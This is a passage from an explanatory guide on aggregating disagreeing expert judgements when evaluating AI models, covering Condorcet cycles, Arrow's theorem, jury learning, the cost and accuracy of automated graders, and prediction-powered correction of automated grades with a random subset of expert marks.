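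A developer could separate persuasion from conformity by changing what experts see between rounds. After everyone has voted privately, some experts would see only the vote count, some only the anonymous reasons, and some nothing. If the count alone moved people as much as the reasons did, conformity would be the more likely explanation. The developer could also include answers with planted errors that most experts miss, to test whether an expert who spots the error can win over the majority or whether the majority talks that expert out of a correct judgement.

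When experts change their minds on a matter of taste, which planted errors can't test, the developer can ask which feature of the answer convinced them. Some weeks later, the developer can privately show them new pairs that differ in that feature. An expert who was persuaded should apply the reason to the new pairs, while one who only went along with the group will probably return to their old preference. The developer should keep the private votes from before the discussion in any case, because they are the only record of what each expert thought independently.

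## Combining experts who disagree and extending scarce judgements

Some disagreement remains after training, rubrics and discussion, and the developer has to combine the experts' judgements into a decision. The usual methods are a majority vote for choices and an average for scores, but both can go wrong with as few as three experts.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose three experts rank three candidate models as follows.

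| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Expert 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Expert 3 | Z | X | Y |

Experts 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, experts 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and experts 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each expert is consistent, but the three 2-to-1 majorities form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. A developer who compares X with Y and then compares the winner with Z will choose Z. Starting with Y and Z leads to X, and starting with Z and X leads to Y, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner.

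Averaging the ranks doesn't help, because every model has an average rank of 2. Scores can break the tie, but perhaps for a bad reason. If expert 1 gives X, Y and Z scores of 5, 3 and 1, while the other two experts give their first, second and third choices 5, 4 and 3, X has the highest average (4.0, against 3.7 for Y and 3.3 for Z). Expert 1 may feel more strongly than the others or may just use more of the scale, and the scores don't show which.

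Three experts who ranked three models at random would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more judges, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. It also shows that one score per answer can represent the majority's preferences only if there is no cycle.

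Their proof assumes that judges draw their rankings at random, though some rankings can be more likely than others. Real experts share many preferences, which makes cycles rarer. A cycle among the worst answers also hardly matters to a developer who needs only the best one. The chance that one answer beats all the others by majority falls more slowly. With three judges, it roughly halves when the number of answers quadruples.

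An odd number of experts can't produce a cycle if they disagree along only one dimension. For example, they might all place the models on the same line from most to least cautious, with each expert liking a model less the further it lies from their ideal in either direction. With three models, the middle one is then never anyone's last choice. In the table, each model is someone's last choice, so no such line exists, as Morreau (2025) derives in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* from a result by the economist Duncan Black. Cycles are therefore more of a concern when experts weigh several qualities differently, such as accuracy, tone and caution.

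### What Arrow's theorem rules out

No voting rule removes the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must place A above B. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person's preferences may always decide the result.

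Common methods break the third condition. Suppose three of five experts rank the models X, Y, Z and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 3 to 2, but across all 15 comparisons Y has 7 wins, X has 6 and Z has 2. Without Z, X would win, so including Z changes the winner even though every expert ranks Z below Y.

Adding up wins like this is called the Borda rule. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that a Bradley–Terry fit with enough data and a free score for each option ranks the options in the same order as the Borda rule, so it would put Y first here. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. The ranking then depends on how many majority contests each model wins, so X comes first, and the developer may choose a different model as a result.

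Testing several near-identical versions of one weak model can also change the order of the strong ones. If the developer adds a second version of Z, Y's share of wins against the other models rises from 70% to 80%, while X's stays at 60%.

Either choice is defensible. X is the majority's favourite, but two experts rank it last, while Y is a compromise that nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues note critics' complaint that the Borda rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones with both strong supporters and strong opponents.

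Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that every panel's rankings will be hard to combine, and with only two candidate models a majority vote meets all the conditions. The theorem doesn't cover scores, which show strength of preference as well as order, but scores help only if a 4 means the same thing to every expert. Averaging still works when the experts share one standard and differ only by chance.

### Keeping the disagreement

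A developer can also keep every label and train a model to predict how the labels will divide, for example that half of psychiatrists would score a response 4 and half would score it 2. This is the simplest way to avoid reducing the votes to one verdict. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that shows how much disagreement a single verdict can hide. A classifier of toxic online comments had an AUC of 0.95 by the usual measure, but 0.73 once the researchers properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. However, a predicted split doesn't show who disagrees or why.

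Fitting a separate preference model for each expert, as Cousins and colleagues did for kidney choices, shows who disagrees but requires many answers per person. A developer might instead fit one model per field or school of thought. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested this with scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. The researchers trained models to predict which of two items the same scientist had rated higher, so differences in harshness between scientists cancelled out. The biology model was right on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability.

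Models for single fields did only slightly better than one general model, and only in fields with plenty of data. This suggests that scientists in different fields mostly share a standard, although an average over a field can still hide disagreement between schools of thought within it. Training on experts' ratings mattered much more than specializing by field. The best ready-made reward model scored between 49% and 55%, close to guessing.

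Gordon and colleagues let a decision-maker choose whose judgement counts. Their program learns to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new comment. A moderator specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the program repeatedly fills the seats with matching people from the dataset. It averages the predicted scores within each jury and takes the median across juries. It also shows how many juries would have ruled differently and finds the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict.

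Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the original dataset. Their juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The program's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same score for every juror. The experiment shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but it can't show that the new verdicts are better, because by choosing the juries the moderators also chose the standard for judging the verdicts.

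A clinic could use the same method to give more seats to psychiatrists with a particular approach. But a manager could also try different juries until one approved the model they already wanted. Fixing the jury's membership before anyone sees the results would prevent this, and publishing it would let others challenge the choice.

The remaining option is to offer several models. In the example with the cycle, each expert could use their own favourite. Liu and colleagues study an automated version, in which a language model learns to give answers that people prefer to a rival model's. If one answer beats every other by majority, the trained model gives only that answer. Otherwise it varies its answers, and with X, Y and Z it would give each a third of the time.

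Liu and colleagues say this preserves minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no majority winner. If 51% of physicians prefer one answer to every alternative, the other 49% never see the answer they prefer. Liu and colleagues' results are theorems about an idealised model, so they don't show whether users would be happier with varied answers. Letting each clinic choose its own model seems better than a lottery, but someone has to test and maintain every model on offer.

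### When one standard is better

Sometimes a developer has good reason to insist on one standard. A safety filter needs a single cut-off, and two patients with the same symptoms shouldn't get different doses because their clinics follow different schools of thought. When experts disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, and giving each a model that shares their belief would preserve the error.

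Averages can also be informative when individual grades are unreliable. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), experts disagreed substantially about individual statements in answers on German tax law. An automated grader still ranked 59 statements similarly to the experts' average grades (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, was 0.72). The average seems to reflect a shared judgement that was obscured by noise in the individual grades. But the correlation doesn't show that the experts were right about tax law, since the grader may have made the same mistakes.

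Even a developer who wants a single standard has reason to keep the individual labels. Gordon and colleagues predicted each person's label and combined the predictions, which gave an average error of 0.27 in predicting the group's label. A model trained directly on the group's labels had an average error of 0.41.

### What expert grading costs

Every method so far needs experts' time. In GDPval, testing one model took nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. At just over an hour per comparison, that is about 2,000 hours, close to one person's working year. The true figure may be higher, because Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals took 109 minutes on average, at a cost of about $86 in wages, the first time they graded a given task. Each new model also needs new comparisons.

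To save time, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time by the same measure. If chance agreement is about 50%, the grader exceeded chance by about three-quarters as much as a second professional did. It agreed with the professionals less often about work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that language models often favour their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access and handling sound badly. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

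Zhao and colleagues had language models predict 2,000 of the SciArena votes, leaving out ties. The most accurate model, o3, was right 65.1% of the time and the least accurate 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second researcher agreed with the first on 82% of questions.

Asking such a grader again is unlikely to help much. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tested four automated judges of scientific answers with different instructions. Asking them to reason before answering changed 5–16% of their verdicts, and telling them to ignore length changed only 1–3%. This second result could mean that length had little influence to begin with, or that the instruction didn't remove its influence. Since most verdicts didn't change, the judges' mistakes are probably stable too, so repeating the question won't average them out.

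### Newer graders

Automated graders do much better when a rubric leaves little to interpret. On the narrow criteria in MKA, a grader that can inspect files agreed with specialists 96.2% of the time, while specialists agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. Singh and colleagues describe this as 96.4% of the agreement between specialists, though the grader disagreed with a specialist on 3.8% of criteria and specialists disagreed with each other on 0.2%. Some of the grader's errors came from rejecting wording that specialists accepted as equivalent.

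The graders also tend to do poorly on criteria that divide experts. In the study of empathy, the median kappa was 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts and 0.58 between experts, and the model generally did best on the questions where experts agreed most. However, Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of three experts, which is steadier than one person's score, so the model had an advantage over an expert who was compared with a single colleague.

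The form of the question matters for graders as well. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts checked GPT-4o's judgements of revised eligibility criteria. On a scale from 0 to 4, the weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 found between experts. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa was 0.29, though with a large margin of error.

A grader can also rank work well while giving it the wrong marks. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared recent models with the teaching assistants who had given 56 student projects marks out of 100.

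| Grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation, but its marks were 41 points too low on average. Part of the gap may be because the graders used a slightly different rubric and had no report on how the code ran. If these marks decided who passed, most students would fail.

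Asking experts to approve automated scores is a weak check. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), automated scores averaged 6.4 points higher than the experts' scores, and only 40% were within 10 points of them. Yet when the experts later saw the automated scores, they called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. They may have recognised that the same work could reasonably receive different scores, or they may have deferred to the automated grader. Experts should therefore grade the work before they see the automated score.

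### Correcting many automated grades with a few expert ones

If experts grade even a small part of the work, a developer can estimate a grader's average error and subtract it. Let fᵢ be the automated grade for output i and hᵢ the grade an expert would give it. For each output, hᵢ = fᵢ − (fᵢ − hᵢ), so over all N outputs

average expert grade = average automated grade − average gap.

The developer can calculate the average automated grade exactly, because the grader has marked everything. The average gap is unknown, but experts can grade a random subset of n outputs to estimate it. This gives

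estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − hᵢ),

where the first sum covers all N outputs and the second covers only the n that experts graded. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, propose it for companies that want to test a language model on their own work. They point out that the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is, because a random subset has the same gap, on average, as the full set.

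Suppose an automated grader marks 1,000 answers and gives them an average of 78 out of 100. Experts mark a random 100 of these and give them an average of 71, while the grader's average for the same 100 is 80. The grader's average is 9 points higher than the experts', so the estimate of the experts' average for all 1,000 answers is 78 − 9 = 69. This is lower than 71 because the 100 answers were probably a little better than the rest, since the grader gave them a higher average.

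The correction removes bias, but the precision of the result still depends heavily on the number of expert marks. If both sets of marks have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate at 0.7, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the 100 expert marks alone. Experts would have to mark about 156 answers to reach 1.5 without the grader, so the 1,000 automated marks replace about 56 expert marks.

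With a weaker automated grader, the correction can make the estimate less precise than one based on the experts' grades alone. This happens if the two sets of grades are equally spread out and correlate at less than 0.5, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did with the teaching assistants'. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later version of the method that solves this by adjusting how much the automated grades count. With the best adjustment and a very large number of automated grades, each expert grade gives as much precision as about 1/(1 − r²) expert grades used alone, where r is the correlation. That is about two grades for a correlation of 0.7 and five for 0.9.

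Another way to improve precision is to use different graders for different outputs. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a program learns from expert scores to predict when each automated judge will come close to an expert. A developer could rely on the judges predicted to come closest and still correct the result with expert grades, as long as those grades weren't used to train the program.

### What the correction assumes

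The subset must be random, because experts who grade only the answers that look doubtful will probably find a larger gap than they would in the rest. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), an automated grader matched the human verdict on 92 of 99 answers in a random sample and on 106 of 120 in a larger set. If the larger set included the whole sample, the grader matched on only 14 of the other 21.

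Programs that choose each comparison based on earlier votes also break this assumption. Most versions of the correction don't account for this, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proposes one that does. Experts need to grade the outputs that the grader can't, such as those from the 12 GDPval tasks.

To compare models, the developer needs a random subset for each one, because a grader's errors may differ between models. Suppose the grader gives model A an average of 72 and model B an average of 77, but its marks are 5 points too high for A and 15 too high for B. Correcting each model separately gives 67 for A and 62 for B. Subtracting the average error of 10 points from both would leave B ahead.

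The expert grades must also be good enough to serve as the target, because the correction estimates how the experts would have graded every output, including their mistakes. If rushed physicians reward length or miss wrong doses, the corrected score will reflect those mistakes, even if the automated grader caught the wrong doses.

*EnterpriseVal* counts a measure only if the experts' kappa is at least 0.6, and otherwise requires a new rubric. Rewriting the rubric makes sense when it is unclear, but may not help when experts want different things. This rule would exclude the professionals' overall preferences in GDPval, because their chance-corrected agreement was at most about 0.42.

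When experts have different standards, the developer has to choose a panel before correcting an automated grader's scores. Suppose the grader gave the mental-health responses an average of 3.5 for boundaries and disclaimers. Correcting that average with a random sample of Rater A's scores would give about 3.8, while using Rater C's would give about 2.1. Each result would be an unbiased estimate of that particular psychiatrist's average score.
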